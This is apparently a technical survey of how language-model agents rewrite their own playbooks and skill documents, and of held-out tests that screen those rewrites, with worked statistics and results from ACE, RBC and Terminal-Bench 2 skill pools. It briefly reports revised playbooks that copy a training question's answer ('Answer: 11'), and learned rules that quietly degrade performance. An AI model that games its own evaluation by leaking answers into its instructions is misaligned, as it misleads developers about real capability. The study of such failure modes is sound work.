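# Held-out tests for accepting an agent's revisions to its own instructions

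## How agents revise their own instructions, and what a held-out test adds

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, usually with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Its behavior depends on the model's weights, which are set by training, and on its *instructions*, the text that the program gives the model before the work starts. The instructions may include a system prompt, a playbook, a list of rules, or a skill document (a reusable file of procedures for one kind of task).

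An agent's instructions are much easier to change than its model's weights. Companies keep the weights of many strong models private, and retraining an open model takes data and money, but instructions are text that anyone can edit. So developers now often have a model read records of the agent's past runs, work out what went wrong, and rewrite the instructions. Many of these rewrites read well but make the agent worse. A common safeguard is a held-out test, in which the developer tries each rewrite on tasks that weren't used to write it and keeps it only if the measured result is good enough.

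### The revision loop

The process runs in rounds, and each round has the same steps.

1. The agent works on a batch of tasks under its current instructions, and the program records messages, tool calls, answers and scores.
2. A model reads those records and proposes changes. This step is *reflection*. The reflecting model may be the agent's own or a separate, often stronger one.
3. The model writes the changes into a new version of the instructions, the *candidate*. The version in use is the *incumbent*.
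4. A rule, the *gate*, decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent.
5. The next round starts from whichever version survived.

*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) includes the fourth step in its notation. The model's output in round $r$ is a candidate, $\hat{s}_{r+1}$. It becomes the next skill document if its validation score is no lower than that of the current document, $s_r$. Otherwise, the program keeps $s_r$ for the next round.

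Many systems use much weaker checks before accepting a revision. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares five methods for evolving skill documents, and only two of them test the revised document and the current one on separate validation cases before saving anything. The other three have no performance test, and one of them accepts any non-empty document that differs from the current version.

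*Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), a how-to guide from OpenAI, gives an engineering example of this loop, using an agent that summarizes sections of a drug-approval document. Four automatic graders score the summaries, and a model rewrites the prompt until the combined score reaches a target such as 0.8 or the retries run out. A version that reaches the target replaces the baseline, and the next iteration builds on it.

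In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempts a task and receives a verdict. If it fails, it writes a short reflection on the failure and tries the same task again with the reflection in memory. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model drafts, criticizes and rewrites a single output. This worked well for dialogue but poorly for mathematics, where ChatGPT's criticism amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Neither method produced instructions for reuse on later tasks. OPRO, introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), produces reusable prompts by showing a model earlier instructions with their measured scores and asking for a better one.

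### Why a convincing diagnosis can produce a bad instruction

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reports an experiment that measured separately whether a revision fixes a failure and whether it improves the agent. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions under a three-line playbook. The model then saw one question it had failed, with the correct answer, and wrote a diagnosis and a revised playbook. Of 27 working revisions, 14 fixed the question the model had seen, but average accuracy fell by 19 points.

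With the original playbook, the agent failed 37 questions and solved 143. The revisions repaired 28% of the failures, about 10 questions, and broke 31% of the correct answers, about 44. The agent writes each revision in response to a failure, but the resulting instruction applies to every task, including those it already solved. With these proportions, a revision that repairs 28% of the failures must break no more than about 7% of the correct answers to avoid a net loss.

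Much of the damage came from the length and format of the answers rather than the reasoning. The original playbook contained a line that limited the length of the answer and fixed its final format, and most revisions rewrote that line. More than half of the broken answers failed because they ran out of space, used another format, or lacked an answer line. Some of the 19-point loss therefore reflects strict scoring and a small model that was allowed to damage its own output format. Under more lenient scoring, the loss was still about 10 points. In a second study, He put the format rule out of the editor's reach, and revisions of the clean playbook lowered accuracy on fresh questions by 0.2 to 1.0 points. The large loss is therefore avoidable, but no procedure He tried on the clean playbook produced a clear average gain.

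A diagnosis can also be wrong. He planted a bad rule to write counts in words, so the agent answered "five" where the answer key had "5". In 6 of 12 cases, the diagnosis was that the agent had not followed the rule, when it had. None of the 12 revisions removed the rule's effect, and two stated the rule more firmly.

Even a real gain is weak evidence that the diagnosis behind a revision was right. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, gave the reflecting model wrong answer keys on three sets of questions and found no significant drop in final accuracy. Their explanation is that the rewrites help mostly through general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping the answer short, and rarely through insight into any particular question. Part of a gain may also come from simply running the tasks again. *DAAF*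 (2026), a method for tracing agent failures to components that a developer can edit, includes a control that reruns the unchanged system, and some failed tasks succeed on the rerun.

A bad instruction does more harm in this loop than a bad reflection did in Reflexion, where the agent usually kept only its last one to three reflections and applied them to a retry of the same task. An accepted revision affects every later task. It also shapes the records the model reads when it next reflects, so the model may fix symptoms of a bad rule without changing the rule. The next candidate is then compared with instructions that are already worse, so an edit that undoes half of the damage looks like progress. Bad rules can also be hard to remove. When He changed the revision prompt to permit edits to the number-words rule, only 1 of 11 revisions neutralized it.

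### Three splits and two kinds of overfitting

Developers who use a held-out gate divide their tasks into three sets with no overlap. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, a system that accepts only edits that raise a held-out score, give each set one job:

- The *training split* supplies the runs that the model reflects on when it writes a candidate.
- The *selection split* supplies the scores by which the gate accepts or rejects the candidate.
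- The *test split* stays out of the loop until the end and supplies the result that the developer reports.

The terms vary. Many papers call the selection split a validation or development set.

Overfitting means doing well on particular tasks for reasons that do not carry over to others. It can happen at two points in a revision loop, and the remedies differ.

A candidate can overfit the training split. The crudest way is to copy answers, as in one of He's revised playbooks, which contained the line "Answer: 11", the answer to the question on display. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) has a separate model inspect each edit for failed questions and their answers, and rejects the edit if the leak score is too high. This kind of inspection works well for plain copying, but a rule that sounds general and helps only on the training tasks is harder to spot by reading. *STEVE* (2026), a prompt-optimization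 method, reports that performance declined over several rounds of revising on hard examples alone, and attributes the decline to overfitting in the prompt. The selection split is the right check for rules that help only on the training tasks, because they don't improve performance on tasks the reflecting model never read.

In the OPRO experiments, Yang and colleagues found that training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points above test accuracy. They still didn't use a selection split by default, because in two trials that included one, scores on it rose and fell with the training scores. If every candidate overfits by about the same amount, the training scores are too high but still rank the candidates correctly. That held for short prompts on two sets of questions, but it is a risky assumption for long skill documents that can accumulate special cases.

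The loop can also overfit the selection split itself, accepting a candidate that scored well on those particular tasks by luck. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a stricter gate, describes such accepted edits as "lucky rather than better". Scores on the selection split cannot reveal the problem, because they are the reason the edit was accepted. Detecting it requires a test split, made up of tasks that played no role in accepting any edit. A developer who looks at test scores and then picks a different version has used the test split as a second selection split.

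The evidence that a selection split is worth using is mixed. He allowed up to three attempts per revision and kept the first that scored at least as well as the current instructions on that split. For Phi-4-mini, another small open model, this cut the share of correct answers that whole rewrites turned wrong from 14.0% to 9.6% on fresh questions. Melcer and colleagues compared adopting every new prompt with testing three variants on 50 validation questions and adopting the best one only if it improved on the current prompt. In their main comparison, testing brought no significant improvement. But they ran only five trials per tested configuration, which gave any one comparison an 18% chance of detecting even a large effect, so this result is weak evidence against testing. In a later comparison, where a model-written critique replaced the answer key, testing clearly helped on one of the three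 sets.

### What 18 tasks can and cannot tell

An agent's score on a small set of tasks depends heavily on which tasks are in it. Running both versions on the same tasks removes that source of noise. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses such a *paired comparison*, similar to the statistician Quinn McNemar's 1947 test. Only the *discordant pairs*, the tasks that one version solves and the other fails, help to tell the versions apart. A discordant pair is a gain if only the candidate solves the task, and a *regression* if only the incumbent does.

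The most common held-out gate, the *simple gate*, accepts the candidate $c'$ over the incumbent $c$ whenever its average score on the selection set $D$ is higher:

$$\hat{s}_D(c') > \hat{s}_D(c).$$

With shared tasks and right-or-wrong scoring, this means accepting whenever gains outnumber regressions. A margin of one task is enough.

Suppose the selection set has 18 tasks. This size is realistic, because SkillOpt's mathematics benchmark has 35 training tasks and the default 2:1:7 ratio for the three splits implies about 18 for selection. Suppose also that a worthless edit has a 10% chance of causing a gain on each task, a 10% chance of causing a regression, and an 80% chance of changing nothing. Gains and regressions tie 21% of the time. In the other 79% of cases, gains are as likely to outnumber regressions as the reverse, so the edit passes about 39% of the time.

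An edit that fixes 5% of tasks and breaks 15% lowers the true success rate by 10 points, but it still passes the held-out test about 10% of the time. The table also includes a helpful edit with the two rates swapped, and a test set of 140 tasks, the size of SkillOpt's selection split for the household-task benchmark ALFWorld. The calculation treats tasks as independent.

| Edit | Gains / regressions | True effect | Passes with 18 tasks | Passes with 140 tasks |
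|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 15% / 5% | +10 points | 76% | over 99% |
| Neutral | 10% / 10% | 0 | 39% | 46% |
| Harmful | 5% / 15% | −10 points | 10% | 0.2% |

Flip rates of this size do occur. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own program code. In an analysis of its logs by He, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Code edits may behave differently from text edits, but trivial text edits also change scores. Changing only the whitespace in a playbook shifted Phi-4-mini's score on 240 questions by between −1.7 and +4.2 points.

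The larger set nearly eliminates *harmful acceptances*, meaning accepted edits that lower true performance, and the gate no longer rejects a quarter of the good edits. It doesn't help screen out neutral edits, whose pass rate rises toward one half as the set grows because exact ties become rarer. A *false acceptance* is an accepted edit that brings no true improvement, whether or not it does harm, and these can make up most acceptances. If eight of every ten candidates are neutral, one is helpful and one is harmful, about 81% of acceptances are false with 18 tasks and about 79% with 140.

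Few real edits have exactly zero effect, and a slightly harmful edit would fail on a large enough test set, but that set would have to be much larger than 140 tasks. With 140 tasks and the same 20% discordant, an edit that lowers the score by one point still passes about 36% of the time. Over a run that accepts many such edits, the agent can slowly get worse even though each edit looks like an improvement.

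How a gate treats ties also matters. A gate that accepts any candidate whose score does not fall, like the one in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, would accept 61% of the neutral edits and 24% of the harmful ones on 18 tasks, but it would reject fewer good edits than a gate that rejects ties.

### Why the best score is too high

A developer often tries many candidates and keeps the one with the highest selection score. That score overstates the winner's quality on average, even if every single measurement is unbiased. Write each observed score as true quality plus an error, $q_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors average zero. A candidate reaches the top partly through high $q_i$ and partly through high $\varepsilon_i$, so the winner's error tends to be positive. Formally,

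$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i (q_i + \varepsilon_i)\big] \;\ge\; \max_i q_i .$$

Suppose there are ten candidates like the neutral edit in the example, each flipping tasks independently of the others. The chance that at least one outscores the incumbent on a set of 18 tasks is over 99%. On average, the best of the ten will score 2.9 tasks above the incumbent, an apparent gain of 16 percentage points. With 140 tasks, the apparent gain is about 6 points. It disappears on fresh tasks because none of the ten is better than the incumbent. Testing new candidates against the same selection set round after round makes this problem worse, and *PACE* is largely about that.

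Selection can find real improvements even when candidates are on average no better than their parents. One simulation of the Darwin Gödel Machine used edits whose true effects varied around a mean of zero. The highest score in the median simulated run was 51%, close to the 50% that the real system reached from a start of 20%. In a real run where every working agent replaced its parent, with no selection on score, the highest score in 80 iterations was 23%. The best score can therefore rise even if an agent's reflection does not steer its edits toward improvement, though these results do not prove that this happened in the real system. The rise also combines real gains with lucky measurements in unknown proportion.

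Separating the two requires a new run of both the chosen version and the original on the test split. It also helps to know how much scores vary when the instructions have not changed in substance. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, a paper on a support system for supercomputer users, warn that small prompt changes can produce apparent gains that do not replicate. When they revise the system's diagnostic rules and prompts, they therefore include null edits among their controls and compare the results with a fixed set of expert judgments.

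## Playbooks that grow without testing each lesson

In Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a model builds up an agent's instructions by adding lessons to a playbook as the agent works. The agent uses these lessons on later tasks without their first having to pass a held-out test. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report large gains on several benchmarks in *Agentic Context Engineering*. Later experiments on how such lessons affect an agent's success found that the same procedure can produce either a very good playbook or a very bad one.

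### How ACE builds a playbook

ACE divides the work among three roles. In the main experiments one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, played all three.

1. The *Generator* attempts a task with the current playbook and notes which entries were useful or misleading.
2. The *Reflector* reads the record of the attempt, with whatever feedback is available, and extracts lessons. It can refine them over several rounds.
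3. The *Curator* turns the lessons into short new entries, and ordinary code merges them into the playbook.

Each entry in ACE's playbook has an identifier, a piece of advice, and two counters for how often the model has marked it helpful or harmful. ACE adds new lessons as new entries and leaves existing entries as they are, unless the code finds two that mean nearly the same thing and merges them. ACE can also prune the playbook when it grows too long, or filter out entries marked harmful.

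ACE comes closest to evaluating single lessons with its counters, but these record a model's judgment. ACE never runs the agent with and without a lesson to compare performance.

ACE can work offline, where it goes through a training split up to five times before the final test. It can also work online, where the agent attempts each task and learns from it before starting the next.

### Useful detail lost in rewriting

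Zhang and colleagues designed the itemized format to prevent a failure they call *context collapse*. Their example comes from Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which a model rewrites the entire playbook at each update. They ran it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email and payments. By step 60 the playbook had grown to 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words), and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed it to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no playbook.

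With itemized updates, no single step can erase the rest of the playbook. When Zhang and colleagues removed itemized updates from ACE, the agent completed 67.3% of tasks in AppWorld's normal test set, compared with 76.2% for the full method.

A held-out gate would probably have stopped the collapse too. The loss of almost 10 points is about as large as the one from the harmful edit in the earlier worked example, and that edit rarely passes a simple gate. Even a limit on how much text one update may delete would have blocked a rewrite that removed 99% of the playbook.

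The paper also claims more broadly that long, detailed playbooks work better than short optimized prompts. Many prompt optimizers favor concise instructions, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this *brevity bias* leaves out specific knowledge that agents need, such as how a tool behaves or which mistakes are common. In their view, a model, unlike a person, does best with a long text and can pick out the relevant parts itself.

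I̶t is true that some tasks need a lot of detail, but length isn't always an advantage.

 

Zhang and colleagues themselves note that multi-step question answering often goes better with concise instructions, and that a game with one fixed strategy may need only one rule. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that revises both the playbook and the procedure for building it, and treats ACE's procedure as one of many possible. The system's playbooks ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, and the paper reports better results than earlier methods with fewer tokens.

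### Gains that depend on feedback

ACE's results vary with the feedback the Reflector receives. The table gives scores for DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld and two financial benchmarks, Formula and FiNER. In Formula, the model performs calculations from financial data, and in FiNER, it labels items in company filings with one of 139 types. Each AppWorld score is the average of four completion measures.

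| Benchmark | No playbook | Offline, with correct answers | Offline, without | Online, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Formula | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 | 78.5 |
| FiNER | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 | 67.3 |

On AppWorld, ACE hardly needed the correct answers, because whether the agent's code runs or fails is itself useful feedback. (The online score there comes from a run that began with a playbook grown offline. Without that playbook, the score was 56.1.) FiNER provides no such signal. Without the correct answers, the offline gain almost vanished, and the model did worse with the online playbook than with no playbook. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading signals can pollute a playbook when feedback is poor. The online loss on FiNER did not recur with GPT-5.1 or GPT-OSS-120B, which gained 1.7 and 3.9 points.

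### The case for learning without a gate

One reason to skip held-out validation is that it can use a lot of tokens. GEPA, a prompt optimizer that scores candidates on held-out tasks, used 204 million input tokens while adapting to AppWorld, about two-thirds of them (139 million) for validation. ACE used 39 million in total. The comparison favors ACE somewhat, since it made a single pass with one round of reflection while GEPA ran at its heaviest setting.

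Timing is a better reason to add lessons without testing each one. Hu (2026), in *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, studies agents that meet each task only once. Such an agent may be unable to retry a task because its actions have lasting effects. For example, it can't send a payment again just to test a lesson. A lesson is also most useful right away, and the agent learns nothing from tasks that a developer reserves for testing.

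Labels are often scarce as well, and a gate can't work without reliable scores. But FiNER shows that missing labels can also spoil the lessons, leaving the agent with bad lessons and no way to detect them.

A large playbook may tolerate some bad entries. Zhang and colleagues tested this on FiNER by having a deliberately harmful Reflector take over at regular intervals. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.1% when it took over at every fifth step, and to 66.7% when it took over at every step, below the 70.7% of the model alone. This suggests that occasional bad lessons do little harm on a labeling task, where a wrong entry about one type of item may not affect the others. It is weaker evidence about a rule that applies to every task.

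FilingLoop is a recent system built for tasks that arrive once. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FilingLoop*, reconstructed 380 reviews of company filings by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. One agent looks for problems in a filing, and another answers the comments and revises the document. After each batch of up to 16 tasks, an evaluator scores the work, and a model then proposes a new skill document for each agent. With $s_b$ for the skill document in batch $b$ and $F_b$ for the feedback on that batch, the update is

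$$s_{b+1} = \text{ValidateOrKeep}(\text{Edit}(s_b, F_b),\, s_b).$$

The validation step checks the document's structure and whether it names the right role. It also rejects proposals that contain company identifiers or long passages copied from the reference answers. If no proposal passes within three attempts, the old document stays. The step checks only the text of a revision and doesn't test whether the revision helps.

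The agents still did better with evolving instructions than with fixed ones. They met 27.96% of requirements, up from 24.28%, and fully resolved 20.75% of comments, up from 16.90%. Total cost rose by 5.8%. Among tasks with a completed audit, the share with a harmful revision to the filing fell from 5.8% to 4.5%, a difference of about five tasks. These figures come from one ordering of the tasks, and the same model acted, edited the skills and graded the results. They are therefore modest evidence that untested updates can help on balance, and they don't show whether each update helped.

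FilingLoop is also a weak example of scarce labels. Its evaluator checked 6,099 separate requirements against historical records, so the developers could have set some tasks aside for a gate, though that would have left fewer tasks to learn from.

### Chance recorded as a rule

An agent can make a good decision and fail anyway. If a model then writes a lesson from the failure, the lesson may steer later runs away from the good decision. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested one step of this process, using a protocol fixed before the main experiment began.

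The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each offered two interchangeable tools at the same cost. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent chose the better tool and hit a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run using the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published system for storing lessons. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the result of the previous run and one stored item, and named the tool it would call first in the next run. Across all conditions, 11 models gave 90,084 answers.

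The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson from the failure, compared with 0.4% when given either an irrelevant item or a lesson written from a success. All the models had access to the log and had information about the failure, so the lesson added no evidence about the tools.

The main measure compares how much a reported failure, as opposed to a reported success, shifts the choice with the lesson and with the irrelevant item. In percentage points, it is

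$$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2,$$

with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 12.6.

Some of these choices are defensible, because in half of the tasks the log didn't include whether failures were independent, and a recent failure could be a sign of a continuing fault. The effect in those tasks was 18.1 points. In the other half, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, which makes switching a clear mistake, and the effect was 4.2 points.

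Good luck had almost no effect. After a scripted run in which the worse tool succeeded by luck, the models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant item. Nakayashiki suggests that the wording of the instructions may explain the difference between good and bad luck, but did not test this. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to explain why the attempt failed and how to prevent a repeat, which implies that the agent did something wrong.

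Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading its own lesson from a failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. These differences would be hard to predict from the text of the lessons. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its lessons but never chose it, while Grok 4.7 named it in none and still chose it 10.5% of the time. A filter that looks for suspicious recommendations would have flagged Claude Opus 5.5 instead of Grok 4.7.

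The rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5% when the writing instructions included a three-sentence note to judge the decision by what was known beforehand. It fell to 3.1% when a single instruction covered both successes and failures and explicitly allowed the model to change nothing. Neither change did much for Mistral Large 4, whose rate stayed between 15% and 18%. No outcome in the study signaled a real change in a tool's reliability, so the new instructions might also make a model slower to detect that a tool has broken.

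Lessons like these would be hard to catch with a held-out gate, because each one does little damage on average. Suppose the better tool fails 12% of the time, the lesson causes a switch after 12% of those failures, and the worse tool is 28 points less reliable. The expected loss is $0.12 \times 0.12 \times 28$, or about 0.4 points. Even at Qwen's switch rate of 39%, it is only 1.3 points. A test with 18 or 140 tasks can't reliably detect a loss that small, and it can't detect any loss if none of its tasks mention a previous failure. Better instructions for writing lessons are a more promising defense. The study covers a single lesson that a model reads once, so how such losses add up in a long playbook is unknown.

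### Rules applied outside their context

Some of the lessons in that experiment were reasonable advice that the models applied in the wrong place. Nakayashiki prints three that changed a model's choice. In each, the advice was to try the other tool if the first one fails during a run. The model used this advice to choose the first tool of the next run, where nothing had failed yet. One of the lessons even included the condition that "the task still allows another action".

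Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, found a much more damaging case when they ran ACE on AppWorld with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. Every AppWorld task ends with a call to the function `complete_task`, which accepts an answer if the task asked for one. The playbook included the rule to "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal as the answer argument". Many tasks expect no answer, and an agent that supplies one can fail the check. With a group of such rules in its prompt, the agent gave answers on 69.0% of the tasks that expected none, compared with 37.5% without the rules. These rules lowered success by an estimated 31.8 points.

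The Reflector tagged the quoted rule helpful 123 times and never harmful. Its input showed that the agent had followed the rule, but included no runs without the rule for comparison. In this setting, it also received only a pass or fail result for each task. When Pham and colleagues gave it the result of each unit test, it wrote no such rule.

The agent probably already had the correct instruction. The AppWorld prompts that Zhang and colleagues print include an instruction to pass no argument when a task needs no answer, and Pham's team took their prompt from ACE's code. If the wording was the same, the incorrect learned rule overrode a correct instruction.

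A gate can easily catch this kind of error if the selection split includes situations where the rule fails. If every selection task had asked for an answer, the rule would have looked harmless.

### Testing lessons by randomized experiment

Pham and colleagues studied the problem in 19 settings, each combining a memory system (ACE or Dynamic Cheatsheet), one of three open models, and a benchmark. The benchmarks were AppWorld; WebShop, where the agent buys products online; and ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. In each setting they grew three playbooks from the same training tasks, usually varying only the task order and the randomness of the model's output.

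The three playbooks often differed widely in their effect. With Qwen3.8-27B on AppWorld and detailed test feedback, the agent scored 78.4 with no playbook, and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three that ACE produced. When the feedback was only pass or fail, all three lowered the score, the worst by 69.6 points. On ALFWorld, one playbook raised the same model's score from 74.9 to 97.5. Zhang and colleagues report one score per configuration, so their tables can't show this variation, and their gains may partly reflect favorable runs. The models also differ. DeepSeek-V3.1 started from 63.7 on the same test set, so it had more room to improve.

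Pham and colleagues developed Randomized Block Curation (RBC) to find out which lessons help. It uses practice tasks as a selection split.

1. A program sorts the lessons of a playbook into eight blocks by similarity of meaning.
2. For each practice run, it includes or omits every block at random, with equal chances.
3. It estimates a block's effect by comparing the success of runs with the block and runs without it.
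4. It keeps the blocks with positive estimates, best first, up to 40% of the playbook's original length.
5. It tests the three shortened playbooks, the three full ones and no playbook on fresh practice runs, and the agent uses whichever scores best.

If $V(T)$ is the agent's average success with the set of blocks $T$, the effect of block $j$ is

$$\theta_j = \mathbb{E}_T\big[V(T \cup \{j\}) - V(T)\big],$$

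where $T$ is a random selection of the other blocks. Random inclusion makes a simple difference in averages an unbiased estimate of this quantity, and every run contributes to the estimates for all eight blocks at once.

The blocks are necessary because single lessons are too hard to measure. The variance of an estimate from $n$ runs is about $4\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the score on a task. $\sigma^2$ is at most 0.25 for right-or-wrong scoring, so 684 runs, the number used for AppWorld, give a standard error of up to 3.8 points. Few individual lessons have an effect large enough to detect with that much error.

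The table shows average success for several ways of deciding what the agent reads.

| What the agent reads | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet | All 19 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.4 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| Whole playbook, untested | 51.2 | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| Lessons picked by the system's own tags or counts | 50.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| Lessons picked at random | 50.9 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| One playbook or none, by practice score | 62.2 | 62.0 | 62.1 |
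| Best of three playbooks or none, by practice score | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| RBC with three playbooks | 67.2 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

Choosing lessons by the system's own judgment worked no better than choosing them at random, and neither beat having no playbook. For ACE, the rank correlation between a block's helpful tags and its measured effect was only 0.21. The smallest model marked most of its harmful rules as harmful, but the tags were still too unreliable to use for selection. Choosing blocks by a model's judgment of whether the agent had reached its goal, instead of by the measured outcome, also failed in both of the AppWorld settings that Pham and colleagues single out.

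Most of the improvement came from a simple test that compared one finished playbook with no playbook and kept the better option. This raised the average from 55.5 to 62.1. Choosing among three playbooks raised it to 66.4, and sorting lessons into blocks added only another half point. The blocks mattered more when ACE's playbooks grew for up to ten passes through the training tasks. In that setting, RBC beat choosing among whole playbooks by an average of 3.1 points, because it could keep the useful parts of a playbook that did harm overall.

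The simple test also took little extra compute. For ACE, growing a playbook took 227 million tokens per setting on average. Comparing the playbook with no playbook brought the total to 278 million, or 22% more, for a gain of 11 points. Full RBC took 1,162 million. The heavy compute use that Zhang and colleagues found in GEPA comes from validating many candidates during the search, and a developer can avoid most of it by testing only the finished playbook.

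These results also complicate the argument against rewriting. In the eight combinations of model and benchmark where both systems ran with comparable feedback settings, Dynamic Cheatsheet's rewritten playbooks averaged 61.3 and ACE's itemized ones averaged 51.6. Most of the gap comes from one setting, Qwen3.8-27B on AppWorld with pass-or-fail feedback, and without it the difference is about 2 points. Still, a format that protects good lessons from deletion also protects bad ones, and ACE as Pham's team ran it merged duplicates but never removed a lesson.

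The formal guarantee behind the final choice is weak. With $C$ candidates and $n$ practice runs each, the chosen one falls short of the best by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2C/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For seven candidates, 171 runs each and 95% confidence, that is 26 points. The actual results were much better: with ACE, RBC never fell more than 0.8 points below having no playbook. With Dynamic Cheatsheet it fell as much as 7.1 points below in one AppWorld setting, largely because the practice tasks came from a different split than the final ones. All of this evidence comes from open models of modest size, mostly with extended reasoning turned off, and stronger models may write fewer harmful rules.

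### When every task arrives only once

RBC needs practice tasks that the agent can repeat, so it doesn't rebut the argument from timing. The evidence on agents that meet each task only once is mixed. Hu tested two versions of ACE in which the component that writes the lessons also kept its own memory. On AppWorld, neither reliably improved on the corresponding ACE-style baseline. With a smaller model, one of them produced a much larger playbook and worse results. On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied tool-use benchmark, ACE showed no consistent advantage over agents that didn't learn. Lessons may carry over better on AppWorld because its tasks resemble each other and reuse the same interfaces.

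Hu then audited 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark itself, and 35 also showed real mistakes by the agent. Because the audit covered only frequently failed tasks, it doesn't show how common defects are across the benchmark. Such defects can mislead reflection, because the model will look for a mistake to correct even when the failure isn't the agent's fault, and may invent one. A gate is less vulnerable because a task that fails whatever the agent does yields no discordant pairs, so it makes the comparison less sensitive without favoring either version.

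Random inclusion could also work in a live stream of tasks. A developer could give each block of lessons to the agent on a random half of new tasks and compare the results, without repeating any task. The agent would sometimes work without a useful lesson, and the estimates would be rough. With 380 tasks, as in FilingLoop, and right-or-wrong scoring, the standard error could reach 5 points. That is accurate enough to detect something like the `complete_task` rules, but not the small losses from lessons about bad luck. Pham and colleagues studied only playbooks that had stopped growing and left growing ones for future work.

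## A skill pool on Terminal-Bench 2, with and without screening

In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed an agent's instructions while they were still growing. The agent, built at the technology company Tencent, keeps a pool of skills, which are short texts that each contain a name, a condition for use, and some advice. A model writes new skills after every round of tasks, and the agent receives the active skills in its system prompt. The team grew one pool by adding every new skill, much as ACE adds lessons to a playbook, and another by screening the skills first. The agent improved in every round with screening, but without it the agent improved for three rounds and then lost most of its gains.

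### Five rounds of growth

Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks in which an agent uses a computer's command line, for example to compile a program, train a model or configure a system. Each task comes with an isolated software environment and automatic tests that decide whether the agent succeeded, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Shang and colleagues used 50 tasks as the training split, 14 as the selection split and 25 as the test split.

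The agent ran on the model Hy3. It began with three general skills written by hand and solved 46% of the training tasks. In each of the next five rounds, it attempted every training task three times.

| Round | Skills, unscreened | Score, unscreened | Skills, screened | Score, screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
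| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

These scores come from the same tasks the model used to write the skills, so they probably overstate the gains. Overfitting can't easily explain the fall in the unscreened run, though, because it should raise scores on those tasks.

A more serious problem is that the fall from 62% to 50% could be due to chance. It amounts to six tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals are about 30 points wide. The totals also don't show how many tasks got worse and how many got better. If six got worse and none got better, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If 12 got worse and six got better, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 24% of the time.

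Shang and colleagues accept that no single round is conclusive, but argue from the shapes of the two curves that such a difference in trend could not arise by chance on 50 tasks. That claim is too strong for the unscreened curve. If the five scores differed only by luck, every order would be equally likely, and 14 of the 120 possible orders (about 12%) rise and then fall. Only one order rises throughout, so the evidence that the screened agent improved is much better. But the paper reports only one curve for each method, and repeated runs can differ widely, as they did for Pham and colleagues' playbooks.

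The location of the peak is also uncertain. The paper describes it as a critical pool size, beyond which new skills do more harm than good. But the unscreened scores for easy, medium and hard tasks work out to 62% in round 2 and 60% in round 3, the reverse of the totals in the same table. The peak could therefore be at either 68 or 105 skills. The two rounds differ by a single task.

Other experiments with unscreened skills gave mixed results. In *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 11 models built skill libraries while working through families of eight or nine related tasks. The models could add, revise or delete skills after each task, with no held-out test. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 8.4 points over working without skills, while GPT-5.3 Codex lost 6.0. Both kept about one skill per family, so a small library doesn't guarantee a gain. Most models could write skills, but they differed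 more in whether they could repair bad ones. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran ACE on Terminal-Bench 2 for comparison, and ACE scored 68.9%, slightly below the 69.7% of the agent it started from.

### Bad skills, conflicting skills and inherited flaws

Shang and colleagues define harm by comparing the agent's success with and without a set of skills. If $R(M,\tau)$ is the success rate on task $\tau$ with the pool $M$, the gain from adding the set $A$ is

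$$g(A,\tau) = R(M \cup A,\tau) - R(M,\tau).$$
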